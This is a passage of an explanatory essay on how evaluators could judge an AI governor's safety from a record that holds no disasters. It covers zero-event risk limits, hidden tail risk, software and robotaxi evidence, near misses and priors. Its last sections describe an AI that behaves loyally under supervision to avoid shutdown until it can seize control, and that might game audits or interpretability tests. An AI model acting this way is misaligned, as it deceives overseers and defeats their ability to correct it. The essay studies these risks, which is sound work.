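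If those tenders were spread across the whole workforce, an official who handles 40 a year would do only two without the AI, which isn't much practice. A small permanent team would get more practice, but it might attract unusually keen people and make human government look better than it would otherwise be. Officials could compromise by choosing the team's members by lot and replacing them every year or two.

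It may also be hard to keep the all-human team's work free of AI. Albania has already enrolled 140 senior civil servants in an AI programme, which Rama hopes will speed up their work and improve their decisions. If the team consults a chatbot about every bid, evaluators will be comparing one AI-assisted process with another.

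## What does a clean record say about rare disasters?

Comparing an AI governor with an all-human team works for things that happen thousands of times a year, such as procurement. It works badly for famines, wars and banking collapses, because the comparison may end before either side faces one. Evaluators then have to judge the risk of disaster from a record that contains no disasters.

### What twenty quiet years rule out

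Suppose an AI governor has served for 20 years without a disaster. If its policies carry the same risk p every year, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next, the chance of a record this clean is (1 − p)²⁰. To find the highest risk that is reasonably compatible with the record, evaluators can ask what value of p would give the governor only a 5% chance of such a record:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

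After 20 years without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the yearly risk is about 14%. A governor that causes a disaster every seven years on average still has a one in 20 chance of achieving such a record. Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 clean years, about three times as long as it takes to detect a one-point effect on growth in a typical democracy.

Doctors have a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If n patients have had an operation without the complication, and n is more than 30, the upper limit on its risk is about 3/n. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when the risk, p, is small.

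| Years without a disaster | 95% upper limit on yearly risk | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 1% |

The 14% is an upper limit on the risk. The true risk could be close to zero, and the record would look the same.

Treating the limit as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. If a human government has gone 200 years without a disaster, its limit is 1.5%, so the AI looks nine times as dangerous merely because it is new. Combining limits is worse because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns, the pessimism compounds. Suppose none of ten kinds of disaster has happened in 20 years. If evaluators set a 14% limit for each kind and combine them, they will conclude that the yearly risk of some disaster could be as high as 78%. But since no disaster of any kind happened in those 20 years, the limit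 for all ten kinds together is still 14%.

### When the risk changes

The rule of three applies only if the risk is constant, but many risks grow over time. If a governor neglects its dams, the yearly chance of a collapse might start at 0.5% and rise by half a percentage point each year. The governor would have about a one in three chance of getting through 20 years without a collapse. In year 21 the risk would be 10.5%, twice the average over those 20 years.

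The rule also assumes that the years are independent. Twenty years of calm in the world economy are closer to one test of a province's banks than to 20 separate tests. Combining the records of many towns has the same weakness, since one shock or one flaw in a shared AI could affect them all.

### Growth bought with hidden risk

A governor can look skilled by taking risks that rarely go wrong. Suppose it lets banks lend far more than is safe. This adds one point to growth every year but creates a 2% chance each year of a crash that destroys 60% of the economy. The average loss from that risk is 2% × 60%, or 1.2 points a year, which is more than the policy adds.

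The record will probably show the opposite. The governor has a 90% chance of avoiding a crash for five years, 82% for ten and 67% for twenty. After twenty years without a crash, the economy will be about a fifth larger than it would have been under a careful governor. Over a century, the economy would suffer two crashes on average, and two crashes would leave it less than half the size it would have been without the policy.

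Suppose evaluators see an extra point of growth a year, and initially think it equally likely that the governor is skilled or that it is taking this gamble. After 20 years without a crash, there is still a 40% chance it is gambling. Better growth data wouldn't help evaluators tell the two kinds of governor apart, because both produce the same growth until the crash.

Promoting governors for high growth would favour those who gamble on the policy. Suppose 100 governors are equally skilled and half of them adopt it. After ten years, about 41 of those 50 will have avoided a crash. If growth varies randomly from year to year as much as it does in a typical democracy, about eight of the ten best growth records will belong to governors who adopted the policy.

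Something similar happened at Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that made more than 40% for its investors in both 1995 and 1996. It often bet that the prices of similar bonds would move closer together. Each bet earned a little, so the fund borrowed heavily to multiply the gains. When Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, frightened investors rushed into the safest bonds and the prices moved apart. The fund lost more than $4 billion within a few months, and 14 banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse. The partners had much of their own money in the fund, so they had probably underestimated the risk rather than concealed it, and an AI governor could make the same mistake in good faith.

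### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers have faced this problem for decades. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) discusses a common requirement that critical airliner equipment fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

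They calculated what evaluators could conclude from failure-free testing if they began with no information about the system. After t₀ hours without a failure:

chance of lasting another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the formula gives one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has only even odds of lasting another thousand. Even odds of lasting a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years. Similarly, an AI governor that has gone 20 years without a disaster has even odds of going another 20, and about a 5% chance of a disaster in the next year.

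Fixing faults as they appear removes the frequent ones first and leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that their basic message still held and that some requirements had become even stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was supposed to fail no more than once in ten million demands. For a newer reactor design, the figure was once in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini argue that if nobody can show that a system meets such a target, people can decide not to use it, use it knowing that confidence is limited, or set a looser target for its early years. The last option makes the decision an openly political one about how much risk is acceptable.

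### Hundreds of millions of miles

Driverless cars build up evidence much faster than governments can. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. Their benchmark was the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| What the test would show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop |
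|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers, if there are no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | About 500 years |

The first row is the rule of three again, and the last assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in the first row, but Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports two in roughly the first 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash every 64 million miles, which is worse than the human average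 of one death every 80 million. But with only two crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from one every 18 million miles to one every 520 million, so we can conclude very little from the comparison.

Two deaths would raise the distance in the first row to about 580 million miles, if there were no more. In August, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Counting his death as well would raise the distance to about 710 million miles. Evaluators have to decide who caused a death even when it happens on a public road.

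The evidence on injuries is much stronger because they are more common. Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found an 81% reduction in injury crashes over about 50 million miles (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

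Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone. Phil Koopman, an engineer Zipper interviewed, estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. Koopman also thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, since an update could make the cars more dangerous overnight. Waymo combines the miles driven by different versions because splitting them would reduce statistical power. Both positions are reasonable, and an AI governor would pose the same dilemma with far less data, because a fleet can drive millions of miles in a week while a country's record grows by only one year each year.

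### Near misses and stress tests

Evaluators can learn faster by counting incidents that could have become disasters. Suppose one dangerous incident in ten ends in disaster. A 1% yearly risk of disaster then implies a 10% yearly chance of a dangerous incident, and evaluators could rule out that level of risk after 29 years without an incident, instead of 299 years without a disaster. If only one incident in 100 ended in disaster, about three years without an incident would be enough.

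But evaluators need that ratio and can't learn it from a record without disasters. They could use the ratio for human governments, but an AI's might be different. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that robotaxi crashes could be deadlier than similar crashes in ordinary cars, because fewer passengers might wear seat belts. If so, robotaxis would reduce deaths by less than they reduce injuries. An AI governor might likewise avoid hundreds of small budget errors but make a rare one that bankrupts the province.

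It can also be hard to tell what a near miss means. If a bank almost fails and the governor rescues it in time, the governor may have been careless beforehand or skilled in the emergency. After a disaster, investigators nearly always find earlier warnings, but similar incidents may have been just as common in places where nothing went wrong. Officials should therefore log near misses everywhere as they happen. Someone other than the governor should keep the log, because a governor that loses authority for reporting near misses has a reason to report fewer.

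A stress test estimates what would happen under conditions that haven't occurred. Suppose a province has foreign debts worth 80% of its yearly output. If its currency lost half its value, the debts would rise to 160% of output. Evaluators can work that out without waiting for a currency crisis. Stress tests might have exposed the reckless bank lending in the earlier example during its first year.

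They are less useful for testing the AI itself. Engineers can load a bridge with twice its normal traffic and be fairly confident that it will carry ordinary traffic. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this reasoning depends on a recognisable source of stress, such as weight. Software tends to fail because of an unusual combination of events, so a system that copes with a severe recession might fail in a mild one that coincides with a disputed election.

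Simulation allows many more tests. If an AI governor handled 3,000 simulated crises without a disaster, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its disaster rate at 0.1% per crisis, but only for crises like those in the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini note that once computers can run huge numbers of tests, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator and the method of judging the results are correct.

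Waymo researchers simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Their software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids human mistakes, but weaker evidence that it avoids mistakes people wouldn't make. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, for example, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major junctions after the traffic lights went out.

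### What evaluators knew beforehand

Evaluators usually begin with some information. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* is a message to an engineering mailing list by someone who worked on a paper revisiting Kalra and Paddock's problem. It argues that nobody would build a driverless car without taking many precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

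Suppose evaluators study an AI governor's design and conclude that there is a 90% chance its yearly risk of disaster is 0.1% and a 10% chance it is 5%. Their average estimate is about 0.6% a year. After 20 clean years, the chance that the risk is 5% falls from 10% to about 4%, and the average estimate falls to 0.3%. This is far below the 15% upper limit that the rule of three gives for 20 clean years, mostly because the evaluators' study of the design had already put the estimate at 0.6%.

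*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using such prior information openly, on the grounds that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Evaluators who try to avoid it still have to choose how to represent ignorance, and two standard ways of doing so give a 4.5% and a 2.4% chance of disaster in the year after 20 clean years.

The danger is that evaluators may rely on a confident opinion about the design in place of evidence. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies how to turn an expert's uncertain belief into a cautious claim. For example, if an expert is 99% sure that the yearly risk of disaster is at most 0.1% but can't say how high it would be otherwise, the cautious estimate assumes that disaster is certain if the expert is wrong. That puts the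 yearly risk at about 1.1%, nearly all of which comes from the expert's 1% doubt.

A developer's earlier successes reduce this doubt only slowly. Littlewood and Strigini show that if evaluators knew nothing about a method beforehand, and all n systems it has produced were safe, the chance that the next one will be safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, that is about 92%. Even this figure assumes the next system is of the same kind as the others.

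### Good conduct under supervision

These calculations assume that the governor will keep behaving as it has. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on why safety tests can mislead, compares the problem to King Lear's. Lear divides his kingdom between two daughters who flatter him while he is deciding, then show their contempt once they have power over him. An AI that wants to avoid being shut down could similarly behave well for as long as people can shut it down.

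A longer clean record doesn't help evaluators detect an AI governor that would govern perfectly until it had an opportunity to seize control. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that a governor is like this. Until the opportunity comes, a clean record is exactly as likely from this governor as from a loyal one, so the chance is still 5% whether the record covers 20 years or 299.

The governor's conduct can also change without any bad intentions. Removing a minister's veto puts the governor in situations unlike those its developers trained and tested it in, and AI systems are often less predictable in unfamiliar situations.

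Officials could hide some of the supervision by auditing decisions at random. If the governor can't tell which decisions they will check, its conduct in the audited cases is good evidence about the rest. But it would be very hard to stage a convincing opportunity to take over a country. Testers also found in 2026 that recent models often suspect they are being tested. This suspicion isn't evidence of bad intentions, because a model may suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. But it makes good test results less informative about what the model would do if it were sure nobody was watching. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, expects the safety of advanced AI to depend increasingly on such oversight. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how that oversight could deteriorate.

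A good reply is that evaluators can study what goes on inside the model as well as how it behaves. Suppose an internal test catches 80% of disloyal AIs and wrongly flags 5% of loyal ones. If a governor with a 5% chance of being disloyal passes, that chance falls to about 1.1%. One such test would provide more reassurance than three centuries of good conduct under supervision.

The 80% is invented, and the real figure would be hard to measure without a collection of AIs known to be disloyal. Researchers can train AIs to deceive on purpose and see how many the test catches, but an AI that became deceptive by accident might look different inside. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* also considers whether an AI could arrange its own internal workings to mislead such a test, and suggests that this would be considerably harder than merely behaving well, at least for AIs of roughly human ability.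 Unlike a track record, evidence from inside the model doesn't take years to build up, so officials could repeat the test on every new version before it takes office.
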